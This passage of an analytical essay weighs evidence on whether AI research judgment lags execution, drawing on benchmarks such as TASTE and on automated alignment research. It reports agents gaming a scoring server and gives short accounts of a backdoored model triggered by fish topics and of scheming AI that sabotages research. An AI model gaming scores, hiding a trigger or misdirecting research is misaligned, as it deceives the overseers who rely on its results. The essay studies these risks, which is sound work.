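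The exact lengths are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

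The same multiple of task length can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder for AI than two-minute ones. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons between 2024 and 2025 fell within this two-to-30-minute range.

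These figures also cover only some kinds of work. METR (2026) reported in a January note that horizons are fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers can train models on the results.

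The order could therefore differ between fields. In biology, people still have to do the laboratory work. When the AI system Robin proposed ripasudil for macular degeneration in 2025, it chose the mechanism and the drugs, and people ran the experiments. This is some evidence of judgment arriving before execution, although laboratory results helped guide Robin's later choices.

### Two long proofs

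The argument from breadth rests on the premise that long projects are out of reach for AI, which is now doubtful in software and mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. The next month, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* reports that dozens of agents, directed by staff, took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

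A checker changes the arithmetic that made long projects look so hard. If a program catches every error at once and the system can try again, a system that gets each step right with probability *p* will eventually finish a project of *n* steps, after an average of

*n*/*p* attempts

With *p* = 0.999 and 5,000 steps, the chance of success without a checker is below 1%. With a checker, the system needs about 5,005 attempts at individual steps, or about 10,000 if it gets only half of them right. This simplifies real proofs, where a correct step can still lead nowhere, but length is a much smaller obstacle when mistakes show up immediately.

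Neither project needed much judgment about what was worth doing, because mathematicians had already chosen the theorems and proved them. The agents needed tactical judgment to break the arguments into pieces, but the checker rejected pieces that did not work. The projects are strong evidence about execution, but almost no evidence about whether AI could have picked Fermat's problem as one worth centuries of attention.

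### Nine agents on weak supervision

Anthropic's weak-supervision project required more judgment from the agents, because nobody had solved the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 separate workspaces, a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored their methods by the share of the performance gap between a weak and a strong model that they recovered. Both models were small open ones from the Qwen family, so most experiments took less than two hours.

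The agents scored 0.97 and the researchers 0.23, but their tasks were not quite the same. The researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents could invent their own methods and worked a combined 800 hours over five days. The result shows that agents can make far more progress than a careful human baseline, but it is less informative about what two people could have achieved with the same freedom and time.

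Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how well the agents' two best methods worked on mathematics and programming, after the agents had developed them on judgments about which of two chatbot answers was better. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where the best human baseline was about half that. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training systems, it gained half a point, which was too little to distinguish from noise. They tested only one idea at that scale and scored answers in a simple way, so a better attempt might have done more.

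The people chose the problem and how to score it, and they gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers.

The agents' judgment also depended on running experiments. In development runs, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents that worked from it did much worse. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, and the agents wasted computing on them that they could have redirected after an early bad result. These comparisons were informal, but they bear directly on the claim that a well-read model can rank ideas before anyone tries them. The researchers' own predictions were not much better, since agents succeeded in many directions the researchers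 had expected to fail.

### Trying more ideas instead of choosing better ones

Anthropic draws a different lesson from the project, which is that a large number of cheap attempts might make up for a lack of taste. If each idea works with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* ideas works is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose an experienced researcher picks ideas that work 20% of the time, and an agent picks ideas that work 2% of the time. The researcher has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The agent needs about 110 attempts for the same chance, which is feasible when an attempt takes two hours but not when it takes a year.

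These rates are invented, and agents that keep proposing the same idea would need more attempts. The method also requires a score that the agents cannot cheat. In the weak-supervision project, some agents tried different answers to a test question and used the changes in score to work out which was right. On programming tasks, agents ran the code to see if it worked, so they did not need the weak supervisor. The researchers found and disqualified these entries, but had not predicted any of them.

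A laboratory that runs many experiments instead of using taste to choose among them therefore still needs somebody to decide what to measure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect that decision to become the main bottleneck in this kind of research. Running so many experiments also makes the agents' success a poor guide to their judgment, because good execution can produce results we would otherwise attribute to good taste.

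### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's next-step test tries to measure judgment separately from execution. It uses real sessions from January to March 2026 in which staff worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments in these sessions where the researcher took a detour that held up the work. A model was given only what had happened before the detour and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

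The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, in 64%. With 129 cases, the standard error of each figure is about four percentage points, so the improvement is probably real.

The 51% comes from moments Anthropic chose because the researcher had done something unhelpful. Almost any competent colleague would look good in comparison, so the figure does not mean that models had caught up with researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models did not necessarily do worse in the remaining cases, since a model that proposed the same strong move could not beat it.

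Nobody knows how common detours and strong moments are in ordinary research. If they were equally common, and Mythos Preview did as well as the other models on the strong moments, the judge would prefer its step about 42% of the time. The judge would prefer its step more than half the time only if detours made up more than two-thirds of all moments.

The second set was meant to check whether a Claude judge favours Claude. It rules out a judge that always does so, but not one with a milder preference for answers that resemble its own. Changing the judge would not fix a second problem. The judge had evidence that the researcher's step had gone badly, but nobody had carried out the model's suggestion, which might have gone badly too.

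The test covers tactical judgment, because somebody had already chosen the problem. Results on larger choices are worse. The best model scored 60% on TASTE, well below the 77% that Anthropic estimates for experienced researchers. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

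Even so, METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the designs not being useful, unless the two statements refer to different models or standards. It is clearer that the models are improving than how good they are now. Judgment seems to be improving at the same time as execution, but from a lower level.

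### Ideas before and after someone tried them

An untested research idea can look better than it is. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They used ideas for language model research from an earlier study, in which reviewers had rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones.

1. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea, written either by an expert or by a language model.
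2. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper about it.
3. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.
4. Si and colleagues compared these scores with the scores the same ideas had received as proposals.

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, expected or actual effectiveness, and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier advantage, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. With 43 projects, the evidence for the change in the gap is stronger than the evidence for the final ranking.

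People from the same profession carried out the ideas in both groups, so poor execution by AI cannot explain the difference. Something about the AI ideas impressed reviewers at the proposal stage but did not hold up in experiments. Reviewers can also see things in a finished paper that may not be apparent in a proposal, such as whether a method beats a strong alternative or costs too much to run.

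This counts against both the language model that wrote the ideas and the reviewers who first rated them, experienced researchers who overrated the AI ideas more than the human ones. A model that learned to predict those first ratings perfectly would have learned the same mistake. The result therefore weakens every test that uses experts' opinions of untried ideas as the correct answer, whether models do well or badly on it.

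The study does not show that nobody can judge an idea without trying it, because the ideas came from a model that is now old and the experts' first ratings may still have contained some useful information. The fine-tuned model by Wen, Si and colleagues did predict results, but it had learned from how ideas had turned out rather than from how good they sounded.

### Learning from other people's results

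A model can learn from the results of thousands of experiments that others ran, more than any person has time to study. This is the reply to the usual objection to early judgment, that a system cannot learn from projects it is unable to finish. Wen, Si and colleagues' forecaster learned from such results, and Claude Opus 5 ranked proposed changes much better when Wang and colleagues included records of earlier experiments in its prompt.

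This reply shows that the judge and the experimenter can be different, but somebody still has to do the experiments. The published record is also a poor substitute for a laboratory's own records, because it omits so many failures. General reading describes many ideas but gives no reliable information about which ones worked, and the fine-tuned models needed that information.

Agents that carry out research can supply training data for judgment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that their agents automatically recorded every failed idea and every setting that should have worked but did not, and they suggest using these logs to train later agents. If developers do this on a large scale, execution will have arrived before judgment and helped to produce it, which is the reverse of what the argument from breadth predicts.

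In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested what agents do when experiments produce results but no score. They gave groups of agents the main questions from three ICLR papers, withheld the findings and turned off web access. The agents, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, chose their own experiments. But they had to commit to a direction for a minimum period and stop regularly to ask whether human researchers would care about it.

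The agents recovered 62.7% of the papers' findings on average. Two other systems, given similar time for experiments, recovered between 14% and 21%. Without the commitments and the pauses for reflection, recovery on one question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. Some of the papers may have been in the models' training data, but that would have helped the other systems too, since they used some of the same models.

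The agents did worst on the question that left them the most freedom, recovering 41.9% of the findings. They often tried to improve a neural network's memory when the human researchers had wanted to explain how it forgets. Du and Chung also found that agents spent considerable effort on directions that researchers considered uninteresting. Experiments can show whether a hypothesis is true but not whether it matters, so feedback from execution improves some parts of judgment more than others.

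### Faster progress at Anthropic

If AI had good research judgment, we might expect to see it first inside the companies that build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

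Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers much more than it speeds up overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI help does not directly increase. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers now get work done about ten times as fast.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that AI deserves less of the credit. In one model that Tadepalli uses,

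software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Tripling progress through labour alone would take about 7.4 times as much labour. If Anthropic also tripled its computing for experiments, three times as much labour would be enough. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to add computing as its researchers got faster, and attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI after accounting for the added computing.

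Even Cotra's higher figure would not require AI to choose research directions. Suppose setting direction takes 5% of a researcher's time, AI does not help with it, and AI makes everything else 20 times as fast. The work then takes 0.05 + 0.95/20, or just under a tenth, of the original time. The researcher is about ten times as fast and still makes every important choice. Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work, which is consistent with the 5% assumed here.

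The acceleration could therefore have occurred even if AI can execute research but cannot yet judge which directions to pursue. AI could also be helping to choose directions, and the public evidence does not show which explanation is right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis might have covered whether people could choose good experiments quickly enough to keep the agents busy.

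A smaller METR study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), isolates the effect of execution more cleanly. People had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's final performance in about 4.4 hours. Everyone had the same goal, so none of the gain came from choosing a better one.

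### A fair comparison

The table of dates cannot prove which skill is ahead, because its two columns have no common unit. Researchers can make either skill look more advanced by choosing an easier test. The best frontier model only narrowly beat the average expert at sorting management ideas into journal tiers, while within a year models went well beyond a skilled person at speeding up a small training program. In Anthropic's version of the speed-up test, a person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

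A fairer test would have people and AI systems swap jobs on the same set of projects, with experts judging all the finished work blind.

| | People carry out the project | AI carries out the project |
|---|---|---|
| People choose the idea | A | B |
| AI chooses the idea | C | D |

The difference between A and C measures judgment, since only the source of the idea changes, and the difference between A and B measures execution. Both differences are in the same unit, the quality of the finished research, and the skill whose gap closes first is the one that arrived first.

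Si and colleagues measured A and C. The weak-supervision project was closer to comparing A with D, so nobody can tell how much of the agents' lead came from better ideas and how much from running more experiments. No study covered here has measured all four.

The missing half of the study by Si and colleagues would now be fairly cheap to run. Agents could spend 100 hours on each of the same 43 ideas for about $95,000, at the weak-supervision project's rate of $22 an hour. They would have to follow the ideas as written, because improving a bad idea along the way would hide the poor choice. The results would only show who is better at choosing 100-hour projects. A comparison for research programmes that last several years would itself take several years, and the models tested would be long out of date by the end.

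## Choosing directions in AI alignment research

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A leading plan for keeping future systems safe is to have AI agents do more and more of this research, because human researchers may be too slow to keep up. Someone still has to decide whether to spend the next six months on detecting lies, changing how models learn, or something nobody has tried. If AI agents develop research judgment late, people will have to make those decisions for agents that work much faster than they do.

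### A young field with few settled answers

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, April 2025) sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, people check whether a score improved. In normal science, they interpret experiments or check mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Much alignment work is normal science, since researchers can retrain a model, question it and look inside it, often within hours. But deciding whether a safety method would work on a system nobody has built is mostly conceptual, and people have a weak record of settling such questions. Attempts to measure how well models handle them are recent. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues combine three benchmarks for such reasoning in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026).

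Wide reading should help less in alignment than in medicine. Swanson could link fish oil to Raynaud's because other people had already measured how each related to the blood. Alignment is young, and Carlsmith warns that it has few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. Even a model that had memorised every paper would seldom have evidence of whether a proposal worked, and publication bias hides some of the failures. The literature is also small enough for an experienced person to read most of what matters, which reduces the model's advantage. Models might still bring in useful ideas from older fields such as computer security.

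The experts also disagree about which work is good. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who complained that people had argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher. A model cannot learn which of them is right just by reading both.

In most sciences, experiments eventually expose bad judgment. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists dropped the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory went against it. The equivalent experiment in alignment would be to give a powerful AI system a real chance to do serious harm and see what it does. Since nobody can safely do that, researchers study weaker models and indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge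 how far the results apply to powerful systems. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

### How TASTE was made

The most direct test of AI judgment in this field comes from Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*. They built it as follows.

1. They took 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic and two other organisations had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have prompted these proposals. The team added some of its own and ended up with 45.
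2. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering cut these to three, or 135 in all. One filter favoured proposals that resembled the human ones, which improved their quality but made them less original.
3. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence. Four of them worked on each question.
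4. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
5. The team kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. A limit of ten appearances per proposal then cut 166 pairs to 92.

Researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their discussion pair 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterward. Among strongly confident preferences, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, whereas averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%. The discussions therefore seem to have added something beyond averaging, but with only about 60 comparisons, the gain could be due to chance. Requiring a two-point gap had a clearer effect, and agreement on the final 92 pairs was 77%.

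Baig and colleagues also had a model classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave. In 21%, they weighed importance, practicality and novelty differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. Wide knowledge would help most with the disagreements in this last group. The literature cannot yet settle many of those in the first two groups.

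### What agreement among researchers can show

Nobody carried out the proposals, so the 77% measures how often researchers agreed, and they could all have been wrong. The researchers came from only two communities, and one person supplied 38 of the 92 correct answers. Like the test by Sternlicht and colleagues, TASTE leaves out close calls.

The estimate depends on which pairs the team kept. Other ways of applying the ten-appearance limit would have put it between 70% and 82%. Four proposals account for 40 of the 92 pairs. Without those pairs, the researchers' figure falls to 70% and the best model, Claude Fable 5, rises from 60% to 62%. The gap shrinks from 17 points to eight, though only 52 pairs remain.

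A model could also score above 77%. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each researcher independently finds it with probability *a*. Two researchers then agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

which is 77% when *a* is about 87%. A model that always knew the right answer would score 87%, losing points wherever the reference was wrong. On the same assumptions, Fable 5's 60% means that it found the right answer about 64% of the time. If researchers share mistakes, however, a model could raise its score by learning those mistakes.

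When *TASTE* appeared on the forum LessWrong, readers also pointed out that the researchers could discuss their answers and the models could not. Both sides had limited resources, as people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models had no web search. One of the benchmark's makers replied that a reasoning model should be able to use its thinking time at least as well as a simulated discussion, but accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. This is a much narrower claim than saying models have worse judgment than a researcher working alone.

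### Nineteen models near chance

The 19 models scored between 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 60%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the ranking is unreliable. There is no sign that the most capable models did best. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%.

Fable 5 improved from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most, a difference of about 11 pairs. It improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. None of the other models improved in both formats.

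Guidance sometimes mattered as much as reasoning. Baig and colleagues tried giving the models the scoring guide the researchers had used, which describes what separates a typical AI-written idea from one worthy of an experienced researcher. They also tried adding examples of the researchers' ratings.

| What the model received | Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 58% | 46% | 46% |
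| Scoring guide | 60% | 59% | 51% | 48% |
| Scoring guide and examples | 59% | 66% | 41% | 54% |

Examples helped two of these models and hurt Opus 5. A possible reason is that the models often relied on shortcuts in their explanations, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. Records of past experiments had been far more useful to Opus 5 when it ranked changes to AI systems, perhaps because they contained results instead of opinions.

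Baig and colleagues also asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more novel, and separately which was more important. The novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but almost not at all with the models' own choices. Those choices followed the models' importance ratings, which correlated with the researchers' preferences at only 0.07 to 0.23. This fits the weak claim about breadth quite well, since the models could supply a useful input to the decision but weighed it badly. However, the test cannot rule out that the researchers cared too little about importance.

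### Rewarding the proposal that answers the question

Many models gave different judgments when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. For Qwen3.7-Max, the estimated probability that a proposal was better changed by 25 percentage points on average. It changed by 16 points when the question was repeated in the same order, so much of the difference was ordinary inconsistency. For Fable 5, the estimate changed by only about four points, whether or not the order was reversed.

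A second failure is more worrying for anyone who wants advice. In an invented example, a laboratory asks, "Our assistant agrees with users who are wrong. What research would help?"

- Proposal A would collect 1,000 questions, add a wrong answer from a user to each, and count how often assistants agree.
- Proposal B would train one small model to flatter users and another to correct them, then check whether the flattering model also gives its own work higher marks.

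A answers the question directly, but similar tests already exist. B is less direct, but it could reveal whether a habit of flattery makes an AI system a poor reviewer of its own research. An experienced researcher might well choose B, but a judge that rewards the most direct answer would choose A.

The scoring guide told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, compared with only 31% of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. Other researchers agreed with the reference on 82% of the same-question pairs, so these were not unusually hard for people. Hiding the question raised five leading models' scores on these pairs by an average of 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but nearly every model scored at or below chance on them.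 A laboratory choosing between solutions to one problem would need to make this kind of comparison.

### Predicting the rest of a safety paper

Another test, listed on LessWrong's *Research Taste* page, tried to have frontier models "autocomplete" safety research instead of asking for preferences. In this July 2026 test, seven models each read only the main finding of four recent papers and proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments for each paper. Another model then checked which of the papers' real experiments they had proposed.

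GPT-5.5 found about 21 of the 36 hidden experiments on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 19 and Fable 5 about 16. The results varied more between papers than between models. Together, the models found all eight hidden experiments for one paper but only two of seven for another.

That second paper described a model trained on ordinary recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes. It passed standard safety tests but gave harmful answers when a question mentioned fish or the sea. The five missing experiments concerned inoculation prompting, a method in which researchers openly ask for bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it later. No model connected the finding to this method. Both topics belong to one small field, so a widely read judge ought to do well at connecting them. But the models were told to propose follow-ups to the finding in front of them, which may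 have discouraged them from bringing in another topic, and some of the experiments they proposed instead looked worthwhile.

The post originally reported that Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 had memorised one of the papers, but a reader pointed out that Haiku was released before the paper. The original check had asked models whether they recognised the text, and these two had probably wrongly answered that they did. In a new check, none of the seven models could name any of the paper's authors. The reader suggested that asking for details of the findings would be a better check, and doubted that any model had memorised any of the papers. Memorisation therefore probably does not explain the results, but the reader's other concerns remain, including the small number of papers and the possibility that better instructions would have produced better proposals.

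### If good judgment comes early

If models soon become good judges of research directions, they could recommend directions while people check the advice. Bowkis and colleagues describe a late stage of automation in which agents invent whole lines of research and the measures of their success. People would act like a funding body, reviewing results and deciding where resources go. Carlsmith similarly argues that people would not have to hand over control to AI that could match the best alignment researchers. People could evaluate the research as it continued and step in when they saw a problem.

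People may not see the problem. Training a model to win reviewers' approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. If an agent also designs the measure of success, a flaw in that measure affects every later project that uses it. Training can also become circular. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as a stand-in for the expert critic of a model that was learning to plan alignment experiments. Opus 4.5 scored 54% on TASTE, although criticising a plan in detail is a different task from choosing between two plans. *rTaste* (2026) found that research agents are worse at judging their own proposals than at writing them.

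Choosing directions one at a time can create a further risk, because several good projects may depend on the same assumption. Suppose a laboratory starts with even odds that its next system is safe, and each favourable paper doubles those odds. Ten independent papers would raise them to 1,024 to 1, leaving about a 0.1% chance that the system is unsafe. If all ten rely on one doubtful assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one paper, the odds are 2 to 1 and that chance is 33%. A good adviser would spread the work over different assumptions, but AI agents tend to settle on similar ideas unless someone gives them different starting points.

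All of this assumes the adviser is honest. Carlsmith also considers AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals and might sabotage research or withhold good work. Such a system could recommend directions unlikely to expose it, and each recommendation might look reasonable by itself.

### If good judgment comes late

In that case, people have to choose directions for AIs that work very fast. This is close to the current arrangement, including in Anthropic's weak-supervision project. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to fix an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the early version's alignment scores nearly matched those of Anthropic's production models.

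Suppose a researcher needs a week to find a problem of that size worth solving, so ten researchers find ten problems a week. A team of agents that spends 60 hours on each problem would finish 2.8 a week, so just four teams would run out of work. The laboratory could then leave computing power idle, choose problems less carefully, or give the agents problems that are easy to score. The last option is tempting, but it could raise scores on honesty tests a great deal without making models much more honest.

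A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that capabilities research might be easier to automate than alignment research, no matter how hard people work on alignment. The reader's reason was that developers can ultimately check capabilities against objective measures such as revenue, while alignment depends on human judgment that may be wrong. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the essay, is somewhat more hopeful because companies will also need AI that can do biology, business strategy and other work that is hard to score. That gives them a strong reason to solve the general problem of checking such work. The solution could still come too late if companies automate AI development first.

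Before AI's judgment is reliable, people can still get some help from it by choosing among many of its proposals. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues had an AI system write 40 proposals, picked the best two and entered them in the selection for a real fellowship without saying where they came from. One ranked 37th of 74 and the other came last. Nobody noticed that AI had written them. The first result is respectable, but people had to pick that proposal out of the 40.

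Carlsmith proposes an order of work that does not require early judgment. Developers would first automate the alignment research that experiments can check. They would then use large amounts of this automated research to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research, which they would automate next. For example, they could withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training, then test whether physicists from other specialties could use the model to reach the right answers. Methods that worked there might help people judge alignment arguments they could not assess alone.

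Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that the first stage needs no major conceptual advance, but accepts that conceptual work helps prioritize experiments. Someone would therefore have to make strategic judgments before the methods for automating them were ready. Success in string theory might also not carry over to alignment, because alignment researchers, unlike physicists, often cannot agree on which results are correct. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a test closer to the real task, in which a model receives the notes, code and meeting records of a finished alignment project up to some point and has to continue it. Researchers could compare its choices with the original team's, but they would still have to decide whether that team had chosen well.
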